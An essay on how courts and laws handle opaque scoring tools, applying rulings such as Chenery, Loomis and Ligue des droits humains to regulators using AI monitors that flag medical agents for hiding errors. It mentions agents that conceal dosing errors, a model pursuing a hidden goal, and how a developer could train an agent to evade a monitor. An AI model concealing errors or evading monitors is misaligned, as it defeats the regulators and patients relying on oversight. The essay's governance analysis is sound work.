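The managers therefore got a better explanation but still lost the profit. Justice Hugo Black had predicted something like this in his 1943 dissent. He thought the SEC's grounds were already clear, and that making it "use more words" would bog agencies down in detail. His objection has some force when an agency only has to rewrite its letter. But the second order also rested on claims about what managers can do during a reorganisation, which the managers could dispute, whereas the first had rested on a mistake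 about the law.

If the hospital regulator were a federal agency, it could not suspend the agent because of the score and then defend the suspension with log entries that its lawyers found during the appeal. A court would send the case back, and the regulator could then issue a new suspension that cited the entries. But the rule concerns the agency's grounds, not how its tools work. An agency could state that it suspends any agent scoring above 0.95. That ground would be clear, and the court would then ask whether the statute and the evidence supported it.

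Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the rule does not apply to legislatures or lower courts. Judges regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never mentioned, and an appeals court can affirm a judgment that was right for the wrong reason. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that sending a case back to a lower court just to get the same judgment would be wasteful, but that when Congress has left a decision to an agency, the agency must make it. American law is therefore stricter with a regulator than with a trial judge, which weakens the comparison that Babic and colleagues draw between an opaque model and a trial judge whose motives are unknown.

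### Scores that the people affected cannot check

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program that estimates how much each teacher raises pupils' test results. The district used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss, and the company that made the program kept the method secret. The teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property, which can include a job.

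The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they had. The union's expert also failed, despite having seen far more of the code than any teacher could. The judge let the claim of unfair procedure go to trial but dismissed the separate claim that using the scores was irrational. The teachers' remaining complaint was that they could not check the scores, regardless of how useful the program was overall. The judge also said that if the secrecy did violate due process, the remedy would be to stop using the scores for such decisions, and the company could keep its secrets.

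The ruling is a weak precedent because the two sides settled before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. The problem was also more secrecy than complexity, since EVAAS is not a neural network. But the expert's failure suggests that publishing a program's code would not always satisfy a court.

A year earlier, a similar challenge to a criminal court's use of COMPAS, the secret risk-scoring program, had failed. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report to the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how the program weighed the information about him.

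In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument because Loomis could check the facts and answers that went into the scores, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence and said it would have been the same without the scores. But the court ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes the scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores come from data about groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the program rates members of minorities.

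The two cases are compatible if what matters is how much the decision depends on the score. Houston's teachers could lose their jobs because of a score they could not check, while the Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one piece of information among several. The Wisconsin approach depends on judges not giving a "high risk" label too much weight, which is hard for anyone else to verify. An automatic suspension above 0.95 would resemble the Houston case. If an inspector read the log and made her own finding, the regulator's position would be closer to the one in Wisconsin, and stronger, because others could check whether the log shows the deletion.

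### An explanation of the procedure actually applied

European law gives people a more direct claim to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, automatically assessed the customer's finances. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the customer could ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it, and the court enforcing that decision asked the EU's top court what the company had to do.

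The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes a judgment that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The company might do this by saying how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

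The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an after-the-fact explanation that is only plausible. A company with an opaque model could still run it again on altered data and truthfully report how the score changed. But a list of such changes may not describe the "principles" of a model that nobody can understand. A company that could not describe those principles might breach the GDPR even if its scores were accurate.

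If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved.

The customer has a right to an explanation but not a justification, so Dun & Bradstreet would not have to show that the data were a good enough reason to refuse a €10 contract. But the court expects the explanation to help the customer challenge the decision.

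### A person in the decision

A company can break the GDPR even when its automated decisions follow rules that anyone could understand. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for blocking drivers' accounts automatically. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's main European office is in Amsterdam. The authority found that Uber had, without any human involvement, temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked those with low customer ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through the platform.

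The authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said it would appeal. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also says its policies include human review and ways to dispute a suspension. It considers the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Sterling notes that companies often get such fines reduced or overturned after years of appeals.

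The fine did not depend on whether anyone could understand Uber's models. A rule that removes drivers whose ratings fall below some number is very easy to inspect, but blocking drivers under it without human involvement would still have been an infringement. The grounds for the fine also would not prevent Uber from using an opaque fraud detector if a person seriously reviewed each case before blocking the account and the driver received proper notice.

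The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's top court, has said more about what such a review should involve. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged a law under which police units screen airline booking records for possible terrorists and serious criminals. Software compares each passenger's record with databases and with criteria officials have set, and an official then checks any match. The court's June 2022 judgment, *Ligue des droits humains*, cited figures showing that at least five in six of the people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

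The court let the screening continue on strict conditions. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, says the EU law behind it survives in barely recognisable form. Officials must review every match individually, using clear and objective criteria, and may pass a name on only if the review gives them a reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. The criteria must also include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour.

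Critics have found gaps in these conditions. In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object that the court never said how many false matches would be too many. Terrorists are so rare among hundreds of millions of passengers that even a good system will flag mostly innocent people. They also doubt that officials facing thousands of false matches can review each one meaningfully, and the court gave national governments little guidance on making that possible.

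### Limits on the model itself

The Court of Justice of the European Union also restricted the software the screening units may use. It first relied on the wording of the law, which allows the units to compare records with "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review.

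The court's second argument was that, with AI, it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged a particular passenger. That could make the official's review pointless and deprive the passenger of the right to an effective remedy in court, which Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The court was particularly concerned that passengers would be unable to show that a result was discriminatory.

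Lawyers disagree about how much this prohibits. Rotenberg (2022) reads the judgment as a red line for machine learning, which typically relies on statistical inference to make decisions about people. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls the judgment a de facto ban on machine learning to the extent that such systems do not guarantee an effective remedy. By her account, Thönnes thinks the ban is narrower and covers only systems that adapt without human intervention and are too opaque for people to challenge. He worries that authorities could get round the ban by finding "the right AI". Kuşkonmaz shares the worry but thinks they would find this difficult, because making such systems transparent is an unsolved problem.

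The disagreement matters for AI monitors because many of them do not learn while in use. Developers train a probe once, test it and keep its weights fixed until they replace it. Such a probe doesn't change its own criteria, so on the narrow reading the ban would not cover it. The court's concern about opacity would still apply, since nobody could say why the probe flagged a particular case. By contrast, anyone could read a checklist that adjusted its own points every night, but nobody would have approved the current version.

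Passengers' rights to information support a broader reading. Before going to court, passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to sue, although the authorities need not show them the criteria at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The passenger must be able to do the same unless state security is at stake. A judge given a neural network's weights would have the whole program but still not know its criteria.

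How much harm opacity does also depends on what else the reviewer can look at. A booking record shows a route, a payment method and some luggage, which rarely prove that a passenger is innocent. An official who can't see why the software flagged the record may have little to review. The hospital inspector has the log, but if a probe flags a lie that doesn't show in the transcript, she has much the same problem.

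France's Constitutional Council had reached a related conclusion four years earlier, on 12 June 2018. A group of senators had challenged a new data protection law that allowed public bodies to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The council upheld the law because of its safeguards. The public body must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, if they ask, explain in outline how the algorithm works. If the body can't explain this without revealing legally protected secrets, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. People can also appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

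The council added that the body must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. The body therefore cannot base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation. Of the rulings, this one comes closest to a general requirement for explainable models. A probe with fixed weights does not revise its own rules, but a regulator using one would still fail the explanation requirement if it could not explain the 0.97 in detail. The restriction applies only to decisions based on the algorithm alone, so a French regulator could still use an opaque monitor to choose which logs its inspectors read.

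### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has three relevant provisions, all concerning systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy, its limitations and any features that help explain its output.

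Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and they must stay aware of the tendency to rely on machines too much. Under Article 86, someone subject to a decision based on such a system's output can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

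None of these articles requires the model to be inspectable. An official could perhaps interpret a score of 0.97 well enough if the instructions explained that it is a ranking, not a probability, and stated how often scores that high are wrong. Article 13 also benefits the organisation using the system, which may not pass on what it learns to the people it makes decisions about.

The three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but changes made that year postponed Articles 13 and 14. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk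 do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

### Notice, reasons, human review or an inspectable model

In the table, a dash means that the ruling did not turn on the point.

| | Notice | Reasons or explanation | Human review | Inspectable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vavilov* | – | Yes, where fairness requires them | – | No |
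| *Chenery* | – | Yes, the grounds the agency relied on | – | No |
| *Houston* | – | Perhaps enough to check the score | – | No |
| *Loomis* | Warnings to the judge | The judge's other reasons for the sentence | Yes | No |
| Dun & Bradstreet | – | Yes, the procedure and principles applied | – | No |
| Uber fine | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| *Ligue des droits humains* | Enough to decide whether to sue | Yes, in court | Yes, for every match | Self-learning systems barred, wider scope disputed |
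| French decision | Yes | Yes, detailed and intelligible | On appeal | Explainable by its controller, if it decides alone |
| AI Act | – | Yes (Article 86) | Yes (Article 14) | No, but users must be able to interpret the output (Article 13) |

Only the French decision and *Ligue des droits humains* restrict the model itself, and both concern public bodies making judgements about individuals. The French council asks for a model that its controller can explain, which thorough testing might make possible, and the EU court is concerned with whether passengers can still defend themselves. Neither clearly requires a model that a competent person could follow from input to output.

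### Decisions against AI developers

Almost everyone in these cases was an individual whose job, nationality or prison sentence was at stake. An AI developer is usually a company, and how much it can rely on these cases depends on which branch of law it uses.

The administrative law cases apply most easily to companies. In *Chenery*, the managers and controlling shareholders of a regulated company brought the challenge to defend an investment. The Supreme Court of Canada heard Vavilov's case together with others, including a challenge by Bell Canada, a telecommunications company, and noted that officials had to give reasons in all of them. Whether Canadian law requires reasons depends partly on how much the decision matters to an individual, so a company might have a weaker claim on that point. But officials would probably still have to give reasons for suspending a company's licence if the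 company could appeal.

American due process also protects companies, and a licence to operate can count as property. A developer could use the *Houston* case to argue that it must be able to check a score used to revoke its licence. However, courts let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards when the danger is urgent. A regulator that believed an agent was hiding overdoses could therefore suspend it at once, and the developer could then contest how soon it must be given reasons and whether the suspension could continue.

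Data protection law is much less help, because the GDPR protects people and not companies. The developer could not rely on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment or on the grounds for the Uber fine. It could rely on part of *Ligue des droits humains*, since the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 covers companies too. The rest of that judgment depends on passengers' privacy and on the word "pre-determined" in one law.

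Article 86 of the AI Act wouldn't help much either, because Annex III has no entry for tools that monitor other AI systems. But EU product safety law already gives businesses a stronger right. Under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which the AI Act applies to AI systems, an authority that restricts a product must state the exact grounds and, unless the matter is urgent, first give the business at least ten working days to respond. The AI Act extends the same rights to companies that supply general-purpose AI models. A monitor's score of 0.97 is arguably an exact ground, but a developer could reply that the score is only evidence and that the ground must be a breach of some rule.

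Administrative law does not normally bind a private company, so the security researcher whose account the AI laboratory closed could not cite *Vavilov* or *Chenery*. In Europe she could use the GDPR, and the Uber case would be her closest precedent. She would have to show that losing the account affected her as seriously as a legal penalty would. That was easy for drivers who had lost their income, but it would be harder for a researcher who could get a similar model elsewhere.

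These rulings offer even less to a patient harmed by an agent that the regulator wrongly cleared. They all concern people directly burdened by a decision, and Article 86 likewise gives an explanation only to someone subject to the decision. The patient would have to persuade a court that renewing the developer's licence affected her closely enough for her to challenge it. If the court agreed, a regulator that had renewed the licence because of three months of low scores would have to defend the renewal on the basis of those scores.

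## Using an opaque alarm only to start an inquiry

Wisconsin judges may read a COMPAS risk score but must give other reasons for the sentence. French public bodies may consult an algorithm they can't explain, as long as it isn't the sole basis for a decision. Both rules suggest a compromise in which an opaque AI monitor may flag cases for people to investigate, but the decision must rest on evidence that people can check without the monitor.

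A regulator can test whether it has kept to this by removing the score from the file and checking whether the remaining evidence justifies its decision. In the hospital case, the three log entries, the hospital's software records and the licence condition would together still justify a suspension, whereas a file that held only the 0.97 score would have no evidence left to support one.

### Keeping the score out of the verdict

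Buijsman defends a version of this compromise. He requires only that people can explain the decision. He objects to systems whose output has nearly the same content as the decision, because the person in charge can then only approve or overrule the output.

He gives three examples of better roles. One is a program for suspected sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down, without recommending a diagnosis. Doctors can then explain their diagnosis entirely by the test results. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and the patient had further tests if either flagged it. This found more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and took less work. At a health insurer, a program automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who assess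 them without AI help and pay many of them.

A monitor that scores logs for concealment does badly by this standard, because whether the agent concealed something is the question the regulator has to decide. A monitor more like the sepsis program would flag the orders placed between 02:00 and 03:00 for the inspector to compare with the physician's summary. It could be just as opaque, but the inspector would check for the missing order herself, and her finding wouldn't depend on why the monitor flagged those orders.

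The insurance example applies less well to medical agents. Buijsman says that approved claims don't need accountability or a way to contest them. That is reasonable when a mistaken payment costs only the insurer, which chose the program and regularly checks the claims it pays. But mistakenly clearing a medical agent can injure patients, who had no say in choosing the monitor. If low scores clear agents automatically, the opaque monitor alone decides those cases, and the compromise protects only developers whose agents are flagged. To protect patients too, inspectors would have to read a random sample of low-scoring logs.

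Inquiries also take staff. The monitor with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity flagged 10,980 of a million sessions. At half an hour each, reading those logs would take 5,490 hours, or about a year's full-time work for three inspectors. A regulator without those inspectors will be tempted to act on the score alone.

### Two students accused of using AI

Universities already face this temptation with software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay that the detector Turnitin scored as 100 per cent AI-generated. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and reported him. The report included no explanation of how the software reached that score, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. Newby denied using AI to write it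 and sent in results from two other detectors, both showing a 0 per cent chance of AI authorship. The university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected the integrity office to consider the file and make its own decision. Instead, he wrote, its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Oelze apparently thought he was raising an alarm, but the office had treated it as a verdict. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

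Newby sued, and in January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. They ask only whether a decision had a rational basis and whether the university substantially followed its own rules. Marber held that Oelze's email at the very least undermined the accusation on which everything else depended. Adelphi's rules also entitled Newby to an adviser of his choice, but he never got one. The rules required a finding based on the weight of the relevant information, but Lacombe had not considered the two contrary results. Lacombe had also decided the appeal from his own finding, which defeated the purpose of an appeal.

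Marber's judgment supports fair procedure more directly than it supports separating the alarm from the decision. She didn't rule that AI detectors are unreliable, or that a score can never support a finding of misconduct. Even with no evidence except scores, Adelphi might have satisfied her by allowing an adviser, weighing all three scores and giving the appeal to someone else. In practice, though, a university that has one score of 100 and two of 0 will need other evidence to decide the case.

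That could be the student's own working papers. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, upheld one because a university hadn't properly considered a flagged student's essay planning and preparation. The university then looked at the case again and found no misconduct.

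In a Dubai case, the evidence that could be checked counted against the student. His university accused him of submitting work that was not his own while he was writing a master's thesis on international dispute resolution law. In February 2024 an investigator from Birmingham Law School concluded that he had generated parts of the work with AI and copied material without acknowledging the sources, and the university dismissed him. He argued in court that detection software could not prove misconduct, but an expert appointed by the Court of Appeal had checked his references and found rulings that did not exist or that the thesis misrepresented. On 29 October 2026 the Court of Cassation upheld the dismissal, holding that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence, according to Gulf News' *Expert finds fabricated legal rulings and false references in master's thesis*.

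Anyone with access to a law library can check whether a ruling exists, so this evidence doesn't depend on a detector score. But Emarat Al Youm's *مراجع «ذكاء اصطناعي» وهمية تضع طلبة جامعات أمام المساءلة الأكاديمية* (2026) reports that the expert hadn't established that the student used AI, and that the student said false references were not the reason for his dismissal. His objection has some force, because under the *Chenery* rule an American court would not have let a federal agency defend its decision on a ground that an expert supplied during the lawsuit. The Dubai court thought it enough that the violations fell within the scope of the case and that sound evidence supported them.

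If a regulator could rely on this approach, it could suspend an agent because of a score and look for evidence only if the developer sued. The compromise protects developers much better if the inquiry comes first. If new grounds emerge later, the regulator should make a fresh decision and let the developer respond to them. The accused should have a chance to respond even when the evidence is as simple as a false reference. Abdullah Al Badwawi, a legal consultant interviewed by Emarat Al Youm, says that telling a slip in the details of a real source from an invented ruling means looking at how serious and frequent the errors are and hearing the student's explanation.

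### What a dog's alert can support

Police have long relied on signals that nobody can fully explain. In 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking and refused a search, so Wheetley led his dog, Aldo, around the truck. Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo could detect, but found ingredients for making methamphetamine, including 200 pseudoephedrine pills and 8,000 matches.

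Florida's highest court held the search unlawful because Wheetley had not kept full records of how often Aldo had alerted on patrol and officers had found no drugs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that controlled tests measure a dog's reliability better than patrol records do, because the people who design the tests know where the drugs are. On patrol, officers rarely learn when a dog misses drugs in a car.

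A good record in such tests can justify a search, but the defendant must be able to challenge it. He can argue, for instance, that the tests were too easy or that the officer cued the dog during the stop. The court did not require anyone to explain how a dog recognises a smell.

A search requires only a fair probability of finding evidence, whereas a conviction requires much more. In a Texas murder case, three bloodhounds smelled scent from the victim's clothes and then walked past six paint cans, each containing a different man's scent. All three picked the one with Richard Winfrey's scent. The fingerprint, shoe print, DNA and hairs from the scene did not match him, but he was convicted and sentenced to 75 years.

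In 2010 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals acquitted Winfrey. Judge Hervey wrote in *Richard Lynn Winfrey v. The State of Texas* that a scent line-up can support other evidence but cannot be the only or main evidence for a conviction. Even if the dogs were right, they had shown only that Winfrey's scent was on the clothes, and people can pass on their scent by shaking hands. Similarly, a monitor that correctly detects a missing order hasn't shown who removed it.

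The court also noted scientific doubts about scent line-ups and distinguished them from drug detection, so its ruling does not show that courts would reject a very accurate signal. But it found that courts elsewhere had consistently refused to uphold convictions on dog-scent evidence alone, starting with Mississippi in 1913.

For a regulator, reading logs is like a search, though probably less intrusive if the licence already gives it access to them. An alarm from a tested monitor could justify reading them, even if most of its alarms are false because misconduct is rare. Suspending the agent indefinitely is closer to punishment, and needs the sort of evidence Winfrey's prosecutors lacked.

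### When the inquiry finds nothing

While Harris was on bail, Wheetley stopped him again, Aldo alerted again, and the search found nothing of interest. Kagan didn't count this as an error, because Harris regularly made and used methamphetamine and had probably left its smell on the door handle. She also wrote that drugs may be present but too well hidden for an officer to find. Both explanations are plausible for a dog with good test results. But a regulator that reasoned this way about AI could excuse every fruitless inquiry by saying that the agent had hidden the evidence too well, so no inquiry would ever clear an agent.

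An inquiry may have no evidence besides the alarm when the alleged fault lies inside the model, as in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment, where only a probe could detect the lie. Buijsman's examples don't address this problem, because in each one people have another source of evidence, such as blood tests, further scans or the insurance claim itself.

Investigators may be able to create evidence that the transcripts lack. The dishonest model in that experiment promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers, so an investigator could pose as a business customer, ask which provider to use, and save the answer as evidence that anyone could read. But this works only if investigators guess the circumstances in which the model acts on its hidden goal.

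If investigators find nothing after a serious attempt, the compromise requires the regulator to drop the accusation. The regulator could still require fuller logging or repeat the tests later, which would burden an honest developer much less than a suspension. Where the possible harm is catastrophic, lawmakers might let a regulator restrict a model as a precaution based on a probe's score alone, without finding that the model lied. The law should describe this as an exception to the compromise.

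### Acting before the inquiry is finished

If an agent may be hiding overdoses, the regulator can't let it keep prescribing while an inspector reads a month of logs. The usual safeguard is a provisional suspension, which takes effect at once but requires a hearing and reasons soon after.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a suspension in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). After a harness race in New York in June 1976, a urine test found a drug in a horse trained by John Barchi. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. State rules presumed that a trainer had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it, unless he could show otherwise, and officials suspended Barchi's licence for 15 days.

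The court held that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing. At that stage an expert's statement that the horse had tested positive was reliable enough, even though nobody had yet challenged it and it might be wrong. But New York law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials 30 days after it to decide. The court found the suspension unconstitutional because Barchi could have served all of it before anyone had to prove the case against him.

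A regulator could treat a score of 0.97 much like Barchi's urine test, provided the monitor had done well in proper trials. The suspension would lapse after a fixed period unless the regulator gave reasons based on other evidence. The period should depend on how long the inquiry takes. An inspector can read one night's log in a day, so a month would be hard to justify. To stop the regulator from simply renewing the suspension, the law could require new evidence for each extension.

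The suspension should also end if its grounds disappear. A university in Pennsylvania suspended a police officer named Homar without pay after his arrest on a drug charge in August 1992. The charges were dismissed on 1 September, but the suspension continued, and the university did not hear his side until 18 September, according to the UNC School of Government.

European law has a similar structure. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct it, or to withdraw or recall the system, within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority imposes provisional restrictions. A monitor's high score might count as sufficient reason for the evaluation, but it is not itself a breach.

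Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance law, lets authorities act in urgent cases before the company has had its ten working days to respond. They must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. "As soon as possible" is weaker than a fixed deadline because the authority largely controls how soon a hearing is possible.

A suspension of AI models in June 2026 shows why a deadline for giving reasons matters even if the suspension is short. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited national security powers. Officials partly relaxed the order on 26 June and lifted it on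 30 June. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary listed the company's commitments, such as detecting security risks and reporting malicious activity. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The public therefore couldn't tell whether officials had confirmed the danger, found that they had overestimated it, or used the order as leverage.

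### Inspectors who already know the score

An inspector who has just read a score of "0.97" may see concealment in a log entry she would otherwise have taken for a routine correction. Her reasons would then cite the log, but the score would have shaped how she read it. Telling people not to rely on a signal may not prevent this. At Winfrey's trial, the dogs' handler testified that nobody could lawfully be convicted on a dog's evidence alone. The jurors sent the judge a note asking whether that was true, and they convicted Winfrey even though there was very little other evidence.

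Buijsman's examples suggest hiding the score from the human reviewer. The Swedish radiologist reads each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the insurer's employees assess claims without AI help. The employees still know that the program didn't pay these claims, but the insurer describes them as complicated and needing human attention, not as suspicious. Dog handlers take similar precautions. The handler in Winfrey's case didn't know which can held Winfrey's scent, so he could not have steered the dogs towards it.

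A regulator could give an inspector 20 logs, half of them flagged by the monitor, without saying which. This would also measure how careful she is. If she reported concealment as often in the unflagged logs as in the flagged ones, either the monitor was not helping or she was reporting concealment that wasn't there. A colleague could reread the logs to find out which.

When a log has thousands of entries, hiding all of the monitor's output from inspectors would make the relevant entries harder to find. One inspector could use the monitor to find them, and a second, who had not seen the monitor's score, could decide what they show. The second inspector would also need the surrounding entries, since the first might leave out a message that clears the agent.

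### The burden of being chosen

An inquiry can be costly even if it clears the developer. Engineers have to retrieve records, lawyers have to read them, and hospitals may stop buying the product when they hear about the inquiry. Contesting a finding can cost far more than the original penalty. Newby's punishment was a workshop, but his mother said the family had spent six figures on legal costs, according to Newsday.

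As a safeguard, the EU's 2024 law against products made with forced labour requires authorities to tell a company within three working days that they have opened an investigation and, subject to an exception, why (Better Regulation, *Article 18 Investigations*, 2024). A health regulator could meet such a duty by disclosing that its monitor had flagged the agent. But the regulator still couldn't explain why the monitor had flagged this developer's agent rather than a competitor's, which an equally accurate monitor might have flagged instead.

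A poor monitor can also look good when it chooses who gets investigated. Suppose 1,000 agents work nights and 1,000 work days, and 20 in each group conceal errors. The monitor flags 400 night agents and 100 day agents, and within each group its choices are unrelated to concealment. On average, inspectors will catch eight night agents and two day agents. The regulator's records will then show four times as many offenders on nights, which seems to confirm the monitor's greater suspicion of night agents.

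The regulator can detect this by comparing how often inquiries find concealment. Here, the rate is 2 per cent in both groups, and inspections of randomly chosen agents would find concealment just as often, so the monitor adds nothing. Random inspections also have the advantage that no developer can complain of being singled out.

They also guard against a problem that the Dubai case raises. An inspector who reads any agent's logs closely enough may find some breach of its licence, such as a late report or a mislabelled entry. If the regulator punishes whatever it finds, every decision will rest on evidence that anyone can check, but the opaque monitor will in effect determine who gets punished. A regulator could limit each inquiry to the fault that the monitor was built to detect, though it could hardly ignore a serious danger an inspector finds. For lesser breaches, it could publish the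 penalties for randomly inspected agents, so that a flagged developer could show that it had been punished more harshly for the same breach.

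## How much of the reasons must be disclosed, and to whom

A regulator may have three log entries, an inspector's notes and a clear rule, and still tell the developer only that it has suspended the agent. The regulator may fear that disclosing more would help developers evade the monitor. The monitor's vendor may insist on protecting its trade secrets, or the file may contain information that would help other people do harm. Each of these is a legitimate reason to withhold only part of the file, and its strength depends on who is asking.

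### When secrecy is justified

A developer that knew the monitor looked for orders missing from summaries could train its agent to bury the order in a footnote. That is a good reason to withhold the monitor's weights and the patterns that raise its scores, but not the rule itself, because the regulator wants developers to read the licence condition and train their agents to report every dosing error.

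The facts of a past case fall in between. The developer already has the log, and learning which three entries led to the suspension reveals little about what else the monitor looks for. But a company that received such notices about 500 agents could work out much of what the monitor looks for. The regulator can reduce this risk by stating the facts without saying which ones the monitor picked out and which the inspector found. Disclosing an overall false-alarm rate helps nobody evade the monitor, but a dishonest developer could use a table of how often it misses each kind of concealment to choose which kind to use.

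Trade secrecy matters mainly because of competitors. A vendor could lose years of work if a rival obtained its training data, but showing the data to a judge or an auditor bound to confidentiality does not give it to a rival. This is why the Court of Justice of the European Union required Dun & Bradstreet to give disputed material to a court or supervisory authority. The vendor has even weaker grounds for stopping a regulator from telling the developer what the developer's own agent did, since those facts were never the vendor's secret.

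Some findings are dangerous to publish. If the inspector discovers a phrase that makes the agent prescribe opioids to anyone, the regulator should not publish the phrase while the agent is in use. It can still say that such a phrase exists, and once the developer has fixed the fault, most of the reason for secrecy is gone.

### The gist rule

British judges have had to decide how much the state must tell someone it accuses. Under a 2005 law, ministers could impose control orders on people they reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The strictest orders came close to house arrest. When the evidence was secret, the government showed it to the judge and to a *special advocate*, a lawyer who represented the suspect in closed hearings but could not normally speak to him after seeing the evidence.

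In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this procedure is fair only if the suspect knows enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. The government may withhold its sources and the details of its evidence. But the hearing is unfair if the government gives him only general assertions and its case rests solely or decisively on secret material, however strong that material is. The summary he must receive is called a gist.

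The judges were following a European Court of Human Rights decision from earlier that year, which gave the example of a man whom the government accuses of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. A special advocate can point out contradictions in the secret evidence and suggest innocent explanations, but she can't supply an explanation that only he knows.

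The judges disagreed about whether a gist matters when the secret evidence looks overwhelming. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, thought courts could have done without one in such cases without much risk of injustice. He still supported a fixed rule requiring a gist, partly because judges often cannot be confident that disclosure would make no difference, since suspicion may rest on facts the suspect could explain innocently. He added that people resent losing a case they never heard, and that the public should not have to take justice on trust.

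Lord Hoffmann accepted the rule only because the European decision bound the United Kingdom. He argued that evidence which seems irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is, and that a fixed rule could leave dangerous people free to avoid a rare mistake. This argument is weak for AI monitors, whatever its merits for terrorism cases. It relies on judges' long experience of witnesses and documents, and they have little experience of monitors. Also, most alarms are false when misconduct is rare, so an alarm that the developer could explain away would not be unusual.

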